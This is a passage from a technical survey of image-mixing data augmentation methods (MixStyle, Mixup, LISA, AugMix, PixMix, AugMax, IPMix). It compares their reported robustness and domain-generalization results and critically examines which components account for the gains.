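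MixStyle also helped on other tasks. On four sets of handwritten, printed and photographed digits, it averaged 76.5%, against 73.7% for ordinary training and 72.7% for Mixup. L2A-OT, a more computationally demanding method that trains an image generator to create new domains, reached 78.1%. MixStyle also improved a network's ability to recognise people on cameras that had supplied none of its training images. The same group extended the method to unlabelled images in *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021). The network first assigns provisional labels to these images, and MixStyle then blends their statistics with those of labelled ones.

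### Mixup across domains in DomainBed

The MixStyle comparison used a small network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that many published gains in domain generalization came from weak baselines and inconsistent tuning. They built DomainBed, which tests nine methods on the same seven datasets, and trained 45,900 networks. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times.

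One method, inter-domain Mixup, blends images and labels from random pairs of domains. It averaged 67.1% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training and 67.2% for the best of the nine methods. These similar averages hide differences between the larger datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Inter-domain Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.4 | 77.7 |
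| Office-Home (household and office objects) | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| DomainNet (345 classes, six styles) | 41.2 | 39.6 |

Inter-domain Mixup's gain on Office-Home and its loss on DomainNet are both well above the reported standard errors, so someone facing a new source cannot know in advance whether it will help or hurt.

Choosing the settings is hard because there are no validation images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings above using held-out images from the training domains. When they instead used images from the test domain, which would be impossible in practice, ordinary training improved to 68.9% and Mixup to 69.0%. Researchers who tune on the test domain without saying so could therefore report a two-point gain that doesn't come from their method.

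Their ordinary training used a ResNet-50 and randomly changed or removed the colours in images. On PACS, it scored 6.2 points higher than Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-18 baseline, a larger gap than MixStyle's gain of 4.2 points. Network size, augmentation and tuning all differ between the two studies, so this does not show that MixStyle would fail on a stronger baseline. But random colour changes also vary an image's style and may provide some of the same benefit.

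### Selective mixing

Some methods choose the partner image instead of drawing it at random. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, proposed LISA, which uses two rules and switches between them at random:

- Same class, different domain: blend a waterbird photographed on water with one on land. The label is still "waterbird", so the background no longer predicts the class.
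- Same domain, different class: blend a waterbird and a landbird that are both on water. The label changes with the share of each bird, and the type of background stays the same.

The example comes from Waterbirds, a dataset in which most training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A network can score well on average by using the background, so the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. The table also includes CelebA, a set of portraits with a misleading link between hair colour and gender, and Colored MNIST, where the colour of a digit is misleading. Upweighting gives rare groups more weight in training.

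| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Mixup | 56.2 | 46.4 | 3.1 |
| Upweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 66.0 |
| Mixup and upweighting | 85.6 | 88.0 | 71.8 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 89.3 | 73.3 |

Random mixing did not solve the problem. LISA did better than both forms of upweighting, but upweighting alone, with no mixing, achieved most of the improvement on all three datasets.

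### The resampling objection

In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) pointed out that choosing partners also changes how often each class appears in training. Suppose 77% of images are landbirds and 23% are waterbirds. If every partner must come from the other class, 23% of the partners are landbirds and 77% are waterbirds. Counting both images in each pair, each class makes up 50%. This balances the classes, which is a standard remedy when some are rare.

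With more than two classes, the rule makes the class distribution more even but doesn't fully balance it. For example, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 46%, 39% and 15%. Teney and colleagues proved that the rule never makes the distribution less even. Requiring partners from another domain can have a similar effect if the domains contain different proportions of each class.

To separate the two effects, they selected pairs by each rule but put the images into the batch unmixed, dropping half at random to keep the batch size constant. Any gain over ordinary training must then come from resampling. They ran this test on five datasets that had previously shown gains from selective mixing:

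- On Waterbirds, the best selective mixing did no better than plain resampling with equal shares of the four groups.
- On CivilComments, a set of online comments, the best pairing rule worked better without mixing.
- On paper titles and hospital records, ordinary Mixup and resampling each contributed part of the gain.
- On Yearbook, a set of school portraits from different periods, blending within a class clearly beat ordinary training. This rule leaves the class proportions unchanged, so the gain came from mixing. Adding balanced sampling gave the best result of all.

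Resampling helps here because the test sets happen to be more balanced than the training sets, or because worst-group accuracy weights rare groups as heavily as common ones. When Teney and colleagues swapped Yearbook's training and test periods, the methods that had helped hurt performance instead. Nobody knows in advance whether a new source will be more balanced.

The LISA experiments, though published earlier, partly address the objection. LISA beat Mixup combined with upweighting by 1.3 to 3.6 points on the three image datasets in the table. But upweighting does not reproduce the exact sampling that LISA's rules produce, so the unmixed pairs are a fairer control.

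LISA's results on new domains are harder to explain by resampling. For three of these datasets, Yao and colleagues ignored the domain labels and blended images of the same class, which does not change the class proportions. Accuracy still rose from 70.3% to 77.1% on tissue slides from a new hospital (with a spread of more than six points between runs), from 32.3% to 35.5% in the worst region of a satellite dataset, and from 29.9% to 31.9% on cell images from new experiments. When the blended images also had to come from the same domain, the gain disappeared on the satellite and cell images. Blending images of the same class from different sources therefore seems to help in itself. Same-class blending brought no gain on CIFAR-10 in 2017, but there the test images came from the same source as the training images.

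### Transformers and large pretrained models

Nearly all of these image results come from convolutional networks trained or fine-tuned on fairly small datasets. Hu and colleagues' recent comparison covers only ResNets and leaves blending inside transformers to later work. Mixup is still used with pretrained transformers. For example, *Advancing Cross-Organ Domain Generalization with Test-Time Style Transfer and Diversity Enhancement* (2025) uses it to create intermediate domains for a model that outlines regions in tissue images and builds on a network pretrained on 104 million image patches.

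For general photographs, much recent work starts from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Users can describe a class in a text prompt instead of training a new classifier. According to the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), the main gains with a fixed vision transformer come from better prompts, and varying the style described in the prompt gives the largest gains on the harder benchmarks. Like MixStyle, this exposes the model to styles missing from its training images, but through text.

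*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) supports the idea that variety of style matters. It found that CLIP models trained on natural images and several other domains did significantly better on a domain new to both groups than models trained on natural images alone. However, models that had seen some classes in the test domain could do worse on its other classes than models that had never seen the domain.

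PACS and similar benchmarks may also be too small to show whether mixing helps large pretrained models such as CLIP. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that they contain too few classes and images to test CLIP properly, and adds a benchmark built from ImageNet data. A gain of a few points with a ResNet-18 on the seven PACS classes is therefore weak evidence that MixStyle would help a large pretrained transformer.

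## How does AugMix work, and which of its parts matter?

AugMix, like MixStyle, alters a training image without changing its label, but it doesn't need a second image. It makes randomly altered copies of the image, averages them, and trains the model with a consistency loss, which penalises different predictions for different versions of the same image. In the original tests on small images, the random alterations alone produced more than half of the improvement on corrupted images.

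### Making the image

Hendrycks and colleagues build each AugMix image as follows:

1. Make three altered copies of the original. For each copy, pick one, two or three random operations and apply them one after another. This sequence is a chain.
2. Draw three random chain weights that add up to 1, and average the copies with these weights.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1.
4. Blend the original and the average: AugMix image = m × original + (1 − m) × average.

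AugMix draws the chain weights from a Dirichlet distribution and m from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With the default α = 1, every combination of weights is equally likely.

Suppose the chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and m is 0.4. The original supplies 0.4 of the final image, and the three chains supply 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the original and 100, 150 and 250 in the chains' copies, its final brightness is 80 + 30 + 27 + 30 = 167. On average, the original supplies half of the image and each chain a sixth, but in one draw out of ten the original supplies less than a tenth.

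The operations come from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the alterations that work best on a validation set. Hendrycks and colleagues left out those that may overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment* lists the nine operations that remain:

- rotation
- horizontal and vertical shifts
- horizontal and vertical shears
- posterizing, which reduces the number of brightness levels
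- solarizing, which inverts the brightest pixels
- equalizing and autocontrast, which both spread the brightness values over a wider range

AugMix picks a random strength each time it applies an operation, except for equalizing and autocontrast, which have no adjustable strength. Li, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Fed-AugMix*, give the strength as (u/10) × the maximum strength, where u is a random number between 0.1 and a chosen severity. At severity 3, with a maximum rotation of 30 degrees, no single rotation exceeds 9 degrees.

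Longer chains give more variety, but the damage accumulates because each operation works on the previous one's output. After several strong operations, a dog may be unrecognisable although the label is still "dog". Averaging several chains dilutes the damage from any one of them, and blending in the original image restores some of its detail.

### The consistency loss

In each training step, the network processes three versions of every image: the original and two AugMix images with independent random choices. Call the three predictions p₀, p₁ and p₂, and their average M. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far they are from agreement:

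JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

KL(p‖M) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / M_k)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when p equals M and grows as they move apart. With y as the label, the full training loss is

loss = cross-entropy(p₀, y) + 12 × JS

Suppose there are two classes and the predictions are (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.7, 0.3). Their KL divergences from this average are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, so JS is about 0.068 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Multiplying by 12 gives a consistency term of 0.81. If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy term is only 0.11. The network can therefore lower its loss much more by making the predictions agree than by becoming more confident about the original.

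The cross-entropy term uses only the model's prediction for the original image. The AugMix images influence training through the consistency term, which doesn't use the label. Three identical wrong predictions have a JS divergence of zero, so the model cannot learn the classes from the consistency term alone.

The JS divergence never exceeds ln 3, or about 1.10, because M contains a third of each prediction and so p_k/M_k never exceeds 3. This prevents a single badly damaged copy from producing an enormous loss. A KL divergence between two predictions has no upper limit, because a probability in the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues give the logarithm of the number of classes as the limit for JS, which is also correct but is lower than ln 3 only when there are two classes.

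Hendrycks and colleagues also found that comparing the original with just one AugMix image worked less well than comparing it with two, and that adding a third brought little further gain.

### Taking AugMix apart

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately by training a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, on the CIFAR datasets. The table shows the error on corrupted images in percent.

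| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain and consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixing, no consistency loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixing and consistency loss (full AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random chains alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10-C and 9.7 of the 17.4 gained on CIFAR-100-C. Mixing lowers the error by a further 3.5 to 4.9 points, depending on the dataset and on whether the consistency loss is also used. The consistency loss lowers it by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Mixing helped somewhat more than the loss, even though the loss triples the number of images per training step. Mixing both averages three chains and adds back the original image, and the table doesn't separate the effects of these two steps.

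Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) suggest in *PRIME* that mixing helps because it produces images closer to the corrupted test images. They made 100 augmented versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used the features of a separately trained network to measure how far each corrupted test image was from its nearest augmented version. The average distance, multiplied by 1,000, was 25.4 for the unaltered photographs, 20.6 for AugMix's operations without mixing and 17.5 with mixing.

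Some mixtures also look like particular corruptions. Besides the motion blur that Mintun and colleagues noticed, AugMix can produce something like defocus blur by mixing shifted and sheared copies, and something like impulse noise by mixing in a solarized copy. This helps explain its success on those corruptions.

Combining AugMix with another kind of mixing can raise or lower the error. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, the error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suggested manifold intrusion as a possible cause. Kim and colleagues instead applied Puzzle Mix to pairs of AugMix images and dropped the consistency loss. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the error by 2.3 points on corrupted images and by 4.0 points on clean ones, compared with full AugMix. NoisyMix also gained from adding feature mixing to AugMix. The problem may therefore be specific to combining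 AugMix with Mixup.

### Results on ImageNet

In the 2019 experiments, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The AugMix network trained for 180 epochs. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the lower clean error, because in the 2017 Mixup experiments a normally trained ResNet-50 did no better after 200 epochs than after 90.

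Hendrycks and colleagues did not repeat the full breakdown on ImageNet, but they tested random policies built from the same operations, without mixing or the consistency loss. These policies gave an mCE of 76.1%, so random operations accounted for only 4.5 points of AugMix's 12.2-point improvement. Mixing and the consistency loss seem to matter more on ImageNet than on CIFAR.

AugMix lowered the error on all 15 corruption types. The largest reductions in CE were 21 points for contrast and 18 for motion blur. These two corruptions are also among the most similar to AugMix's training augmentations, since its operations still include autocontrast and overlaid shifted copies resemble motion blur. But CE fell by an average of about 11 points on the other 13 types, so these overlaps explain little of the overall gain.

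Hendrycks and colleagues also combined AugMix with Stylized ImageNet, which adds training images repainted in the style of artworks. The table gives all results in percent. The mean flip rate (mFR) measures unstable predictions on ImageNet-P.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
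| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 25.2 | 64.9 | 38.9 |

The combination had the lowest mCE but a higher clean error than standard training. The paper's text gives the mCE as 64.1%, but the 15 CE values in its table average 64.9%.

AugMix made predictions much more stable on ImageNet-P, but this test overlaps with training. AugMix shifts and rotates its training images, and ImageNet-P includes gradual shifts and rotations. The exclusion list only removed operations that overlap with ImageNet-C. Still, the flip rate also fell for snow (from 66% to 38%) and brightness (from 65% to 46%), which are not among AugMix's operations.

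The ResNet-50 weights that Hendrycks and colleagues released have an mCE of 65.3%, three points lower than the figure in the paper, and almost the same clean error. Modas and colleagues list these weights beside a standard model with an mCE of 76.7%, which makes the gain 11.4 points, close to the original 12.2. Comparing the released weights with the original 80.6% baseline would exaggerate the gain to 15.3 points.

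### Cost and settings

The consistency loss is the main reason AugMix needs more computing resources than ordinary training, because the network must process three images instead of one. Hendrycks and colleagues left the loss out when they trained AugMix for their later PixMix experiments, and said it needs at least three times the memory per batch. In *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues cut the batch size for ResNet-50 from 512 to 200 when they used the loss, and trained on four graphics processors instead of two. Siedel and colleagues found that epochs took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long as usual with NoisyMix, which also uses this loss on three versions of each image.

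Making the images can be slow too. AugMix applies up to nine operations to each image, usually on the main processor. MosaicML, a maker of training software, left the loss out of its version of AugMix, but training still took 1.1 to 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the network. The delay is worst when a fast graphics processor has to wait for a slow main processor.

AugMix's settings need little tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues varied settings such as the mixing strength and the number and length of the chains in 90-epoch runs on ImageNet, and the mCE changed little. Later work has mostly kept the defaults. For example, *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) learns the severity during training but keeps three chains and a loss weight of 12.

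### What the standard libraries leave out

A program that calls a library's AugMix function may not run the method tested in 2019. PyTorch's version and Keras' *AugMix layer* both differ from it:

- Both only make the images. The user has to add the consistency loss.
- Both switch on brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness by default. This breaks the rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions. Setting the option `all_ops` to false restores the exclusion.
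- Given a whole batch at once, PyTorch draws the operations once and applies them to every image, varying only the mixing weights. Keras also applies the same alterations to the whole batch. Processing images one at a time gives more variety.
- At PyTorch's default severity, each rotation, shift or shear takes one of three strengths, and the lowest is zero. A third of these operations therefore do nothing. In Keras, a whole chain can be empty.

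Leaving out the loss also reduces the gain on clean images. MosaicML measured a gain of about 0.5 percentage points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet when training on the augmented images without the loss, while Hendrycks and colleagues reported 1.5 points for the full method. MosaicML also used the larger set of operations, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

### Is it the loss or the images?

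Later experiments suggest that AugMix's altered images usually matter more than its consistency loss for convolutional networks, while the loss can be valuable for vision transformers. In the PixMix experiments, AugMix without the loss lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 78.2% to 71.0%. This 7.2-point reduction is more than half of what the full method achieved in 2019, although the training recipes differed. In the NoisyMix comparison on CIFAR-100-C, the altered images also contributed far more than the loss.

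Modas and colleagues developed PRIME, which also averages three short chains with the original image. It replaces AugMix's operations with random filters, smooth warps and random colour mappings, which change the images more thoroughly. They trained a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.0 | 49.7 |
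| AugMix with consistency loss | 88.7 | 60.7 |
| PRIME without consistency loss | 87.1 | 68.8 |
| PRIME with consistency loss | 85.9 | 71.6 |

PRIME, which uses richer operations than AugMix, beat full AugMix by 8.1 points on corrupted images even without AugMix's consistency loss. Adding that loss to PRIME gained only 2.8 more points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2. Much of PRIME's advantage on noise came from its random colour mappings, because blending the recoloured image with the original produces noise-like speckles.

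Umakantha and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-Small, a vision transformer of similar size, for 100 epochs on ImageNet with several augmentations, each with and without the loss. For ViT-Small, the loss raised clean accuracy with every augmentation, and in many cases it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by close to five points. For ResNet-50, the loss helped with some augmentations and hurt with others, but AugMix with the loss was among the best ResNet-50 models on corrupted images. The runs with the loss used smaller batches, which could account for some of these differences.

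The loss may also become redundant when the training images are already varied enough. In 2025, Siedel and colleagues added it to a pipeline that combined computer-generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but fell by 0.8 on CIFAR-100-C and by 2.9 on a corrupted version of Tiny-ImageNet, even though each training step used three times as many images.

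In the same experiments, TrivialAugment alone beat AugMix on both clean and corrupted images. On CIFAR-100-C, for example, TrivialAugment reached 65.0% accuracy and AugMix reached 63.0%. TrivialAugment's standard operations include brightness and contrast, which gives it an advantage on those corruptions. But the result shows that a single operation per image can compete with AugMix's three averaged chains.

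AugMix is still useful when combined with stronger alterations. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) attributes this to how close its images stay to the originals. AugMix's images densely fill the region around each original, while style transfer and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through altered neural networks, leave it nearly empty. In Modas and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, adding AugMix to DeepAugment lowered the mCE from 60.4% to 53.6%.

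Researchers have since applied AugMix and its consistency loss to other problems. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) covers both for training medical image classifiers. *Fed-AugMix* uses the loss to protect privacy when several parties train a shared model without exchanging their images. The loss makes it harder to reconstruct those images from the updates the parties send. *EIB-Net* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, uses the loss with the original weight of 12. Label smoothing raised its validation accuracy from 95.6% to 96.3%, and adding the consistency loss raised it to 97.2%.

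## What do fractals and adversarially chosen mixtures add to AugMix?

Like AugMix, PixMix mixes a photograph with altered copies of itself, but it also mixes in outside pictures such as fractals. AugMax keeps AugMix's altered copies but searches for mixing weights that give the network a high loss. With the same number of training epochs, both beat AugMix on corrupted images. PixMix improved on it more than AugMax did and took less time per epoch.

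### How PixMix builds an image

In the 2021 PixMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues altered each training photograph as follows:

1. Start with the original or, with equal probability, a copy altered by one random operation such as rotation or posterizing.
2. Draw the number of mixing rounds, from zero to four.
3. In each round, pick a second picture. This is either a freshly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from a separate collection, the mixing set.
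4. Combine the second picture with the current image by addition or multiplication, chosen at random.

In simplified form, with x as the current image and z as the second picture, the two ways of combining them are

addition: a·x + b·z

multiplication: xᵃ · zᵇ

The random weights a and b are drawn separately, so they don't have to add up to 1. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 in the photograph and 0.8 in the fractal, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6. Addition gives 0.93 and multiplication gives 0.47. Both results fall outside the range between the two original values, which cannot happen with AugMix's weighted averages.

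PixMix applies an average of two rounds of mixing to each image, while AugMix applies up to nine operations. About 10% of PixMix images are unaltered originals, and about 61% contain at least one picture from the mixing set. The label stays one-hot, and PixMix trains with ordinary cross-entropy and no consistency loss.

The mixing set contains 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations. The fractals, which are shapes whose patterns repeat at smaller and smaller scales, come from collections on the art website DeviantArt. The feature visualizations are images computed to make a particular unit in a neural network respond as strongly as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues used units in early layers, which tend to produce dense, repeating textures.

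Hendrycks and colleagues chose these pictures for their structural complexity, meaning how organised an image is. A fractal has organised contours at many scales. Random noise is not organised, even though it takes a long description because every pixel is independent of the others.

### Does complexity explain the gain?

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the choice of mixing pictures by training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with different sets of them. Dead leaves are computer-generated pictures of overlapping shapes, here squares. FractalDB contains black-and-white fractals generated from formulas. The table gives errors in percent.

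| Mixing set | Clean error | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no PixMix | 21.3 | 50.0 |
| None, altered copies only | 19.9 | 34.1 |
| Dead leaves | 21.3 | 36.2 |
| 300,000 real images | 19.6 | 34.5 |
| FractalDB | 20.3 | 33.9 |
| Fractals from DeviantArt | 20.3 | 32.3 |
| Feature visualizations | 21.5 | 30.3 |
| Fractals and feature visualizations | 20.3 | 30.5 |

PixMix achieved 15.9 of its 19.5 points of improvement without any outside pictures. Adding the standard set of fractals and feature visualizations lowered the error by the other 3.6 points, while adding dead leaves or real images instead did slightly worse than using no outside pictures. Mixing only with pictures from the standard set, without altered copies, still gave an error of 31.1%, so the two sources of variety can largely replace each other.

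Hendrycks and colleagues took the differences between sets as a sign that structural complexity matters, but the sets differ in other ways too. The DeviantArt fractals are colourful, and people selected them because they look interesting. The feature visualizations come from networks trained mostly on ImageNet, so they may bring information about photographs into CIFAR training. A test on ImageNet partly answers this concern. Visualizations from a ResNet trained on ImageNet itself gave an mCE of 64.3%, compared with 65.8% for the standard set and 68.2% for fractals alone, so the gain there did not depend on outside training data. A direct test of complexity would need a complexity score for each set, which the comparison doesn't include.

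Much simpler pictures can work nearly as well. In *MoireDB*, Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025) used PixMix with 14,230 grey images. Each image overlays up to three patterns of concentric rings, which a formula generates from only their centres and spacing. These images gave an error of 30.9% on CIFAR-100-C, against 30.3% for feature visualizations and 33.3% for the DeviantArt fractals. On CIFAR-10-C, they gave 9.4%, against 9.5% for feature visualizations. Such small gaps mean little, because the error for the DeviantArt fractals differed by a full point between the two papers.

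Matsuo and colleagues' results for individual corruptions also suggest that the choice of pictures matters mainly for damage to fine detail. Feature visualizations beat FractalDB by an average of 12.9 points on six corruptions that disturb it: the three kinds of noise, frosted glass, pixelation and JPEG compression. On the other nine, FractalDB was ahead by an average of 0.7 points. If complexity helped in general, feature visualizations, the more complex set, should also have won on fog, zoom blur and brightness. Dense textures may help because they cover up the same fine detail during training.

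### AugMax: searching for hard mixtures

AugMix's random mixtures are varied, but most are easy to classify. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) showed this by plotting the features that an ordinarily trained network computes for AugMix images. Few of these features lay near the boundaries between classes. AugMax therefore keeps the random operations but chooses the mixing weights to increase the loss.

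Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the copies produced by the three chains. As in AugMix, the mixed image is

g(x; m, w) = m·x + (1 − m)(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃)

Instead of drawing m and w at random, AugMax looks for the values that make the loss as large as possible:

(m*, w*) = argmax ℓ(f(g(x; m, w)), y)

with m between 0 and 1, and with chain weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Training then adjusts the network's own weights θ to make the loss on the resulting image x* small:

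min_θ E[½ ℓ(f(x*), y) + ½ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ JS]

This is a min-max problem, because the search raises the loss and training lowers it. The JS term is AugMix's consistency loss, applied to the original, an ordinary AugMix image and the hard image x*. Unlike AugMix, AugMax also uses the label to train on x*.

Gradient steps on w would soon break the rule that the chain weights add up to 1. AugMax avoids this by searching over unrestricted numbers p₁, p₂ and p₃ and converting them with a softmax:

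w_i = exp(p_i) / Σ_j exp(p_j)

The search starts from random values. Each step moves m and every p_i by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, and resets m to 0 or 1 if it leaves the allowed range. The search stops once the network misclassifies the image, or after five steps on ImageNet and ten on the other datasets.

Suppose all three p_i start at 0, so each chain has a weight of one third. If the loss keeps rising with the first p_i and falling with the other two, five steps change them to 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, giving weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The search therefore makes a mixture harder, but doesn't necessarily find the hardest one.

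Stopping early also shortens training. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, an AugMax epoch took about 1.5 times as long as an AugMix epoch and twice as long as an ordinary one. Standard adversarial training, which searches for a harmful change to every pixel, took about ten times as long as AugMix.

Making the mixtures hard worked better than making the operations hard. Hard examples help only if they still show the object clearly enough to justify the label. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C, AugMix reached 62.7% accuracy and AugMax 64.0%. Using random mixing weights but searching for harmful operation strengths, such as rotation angles, gave only 56.9%. Searching over both and using a stronger attack that distorts the image's geometry gave 38.7%, below the 48.5% from ordinary training.

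### How much of AugMax's gain comes from the search?

Wang and colleagues reported that AugMax improved accuracy over earlier methods by 3.03 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.49 on CIFAR-100-C, 1.82 on Tiny ImageNet-C and 0.71 on ImageNet-C. Both CIFAR figures come from ResNeXt-29, which was the largest of three networks and gained the most. The other two gained 0.9 and 1.7 points on CIFAR-10-C, and 3.1 and 1.8 on CIFAR-100-C. The ImageNet-C gain is over AugMix, with both methods also using DeepAugment. Without DeepAugment, the gain was 0.43 points, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.44 points.

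These results also depend on a change to the network. Most convolutional networks use batch normalization, which rescales each channel using its mean and standard deviation over the whole batch. AugMax images vary so much that one set of batch statistics describes them poorly. Wang and colleagues replaced this layer with DuBIN (Dual-Batch-and-Instance Normalization), which splits the channels into two halves:

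- One half goes through instance normalization, which rescales each channel using that image's own statistics. As in MixStyle, these statistics carry much of an image's style, so this step removes some differences in appearance.
- The other half goes through dual batch normalization, which keeps separate statistics for original and augmented images.

The layer then rejoins the two halves. With 64 channels, for example, each half has 32. The table shows the accuracy of a Wide ResNet with different normalization layers, in percent and averaged over three runs.

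| Training | Normalization | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | ordinary batch | 89.0 | 64.6 |
| AugMix | DuBIN | 89.7 | 65.0 |
| AugMax | dual batch | 89.6 | 65.1 |
| AugMax | DuBIN | 90.7 | 66.4 |

With dual batch normalization alone, AugMax beat standard AugMix by 0.6 and 0.5 points, and the 0.6-point gain is about as large as the variation between runs. Adding the DuBIN layer to AugMix helped about as much. The full gains of 1.7 and 1.8 points therefore come from combining harder mixtures with DuBIN. When both methods use DuBIN, AugMax leads by 0.9 and 1.3 points, which is a fairer estimate of what harder mixtures contribute. Adding AugMax's search to an existing network without changing the normalization layers should be expected to bring little improvement.

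### IPMix and later fractal methods

*IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) combines AugMix's chains with PixMix's outside pictures. It makes three chains per image and chooses at random what each one does. Some chains apply ordinary operations. Others mix in fractals or altered copies, either across the whole image or only within a square or a long, thin strip. They can add or multiply the two pictures, or replace scattered pixels in one with pixels from the other. IPMix then averages the chains and blends the result with the original, as AugMix does.

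On CIFAR-100-C, the error averaged over four networks was 33.4% for AugMix, 30.3% for PixMix and 28.3% for IPMix. The source of the outside pictures hardly mattered, as six mixing sets gave errors between 28.4% and 29.2% with a Wide ResNet. Dead leaves were only 0.3 points worse than PixMix's own set, compared with 5.7 points in the PixMix experiments. This is further evidence that the complexity of the pictures does not matter much, at least when the mixing procedure is varied enough.

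Replacing scattered pixels accounts for most of IPMix's lead over PixMix. With only addition and multiplication, IPMix's error on the same Wide ResNet was 31.0%, close to PixMix's 31.1%. Replacing scattered pixels alone gave 28.7%, and the full method gave 28.6%. A photograph with scattered foreign pixels looks much like one with impulse noise, so part of the gain may come from resemblance to a test corruption. Huang and colleagues state that none of their operations overlap with ImageNet-C, but they list brightness, which is one of its 15 corruptions.

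IPMix's lead over PixMix shrank on less familiar corruptions. It was only 0.7 points on the CIFAR-100 version of ImageNet-C-bar. On ImageNet-C-bar itself, IPMix had a slightly higher error than PixMix, 47.9% compared with 47.1%. AugMix had an error of 54.3% there, so the advantage of both fractal methods over AugMix holds up much better than IPMix's advantage over PixMix.

Later methods combine fractals with other changes to the image or try to control where the fractals go. According to Islam and colleagues, DiffuseMix blends a photograph with a version of it made by a generative model, then overlays a fractal. They criticise PixMix, IPMix and DiffuseMix for adding fractals without regard to what the image shows. *S²-FracMix* (2026) instead adds fractals only to the salient regions of an image. Its accuracy rose only from 90.54% to 90.56% when the collection grew from 100 to 400 fractals,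 so it needs few of them.

However, the comparison with PixMix in *S²-FracMix* is unreliable. *S²-FracMix* lists clean errors of 19.8% for the new method and 22.6% for PixMix. The 22.6% is PixMix's error on ImageNet, but the adversarial error listed for PixMix in the same comparison is from CIFAR-100. PixMix's clean error on CIFAR-100 was 20.3%, so if the 19.8% also refers to CIFAR-100, the real improvement is 0.5 points, not 2.8.

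### Which gains survive equal training?

Huang and colleagues provide the best like-for-like comparison of these methods. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it on ImageNet for another 180 epochs with each method. They measured training time separately with a ResNet-18. The table shows errors in percent and training times relative to ordinary training.

| Training | Clean error | mCE on ImageNet-C | Relative time per epoch |
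|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 78.6 | 1.00 |
| AugMix | 22.6 | 68.5 | 1.27 |
| AugMax | 22.9 | 67.4 | 2.01 |
| PixMix | 22.4 | 65.4 | 1.15 |
| IPMix | 22.2 | 63.0 | 1.16 |

With equal training, PixMix still leads AugMix by 3.1 points, and the lead would probably grow if both methods had the same computing time. AugMax leads AugMix by only 1.1 points, although each of its epochs took about 60% longer. AugMix could have trained for more epochs in that time, so the table doesn't show that AugMax is the better use of computation.

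The gap between ordinary training and the other methods may be overstated, because the ordinary network may not have had the additional 180 epochs of training. Its clean error is 23.9%, the same figure that several papers report for a standard ResNet-50.

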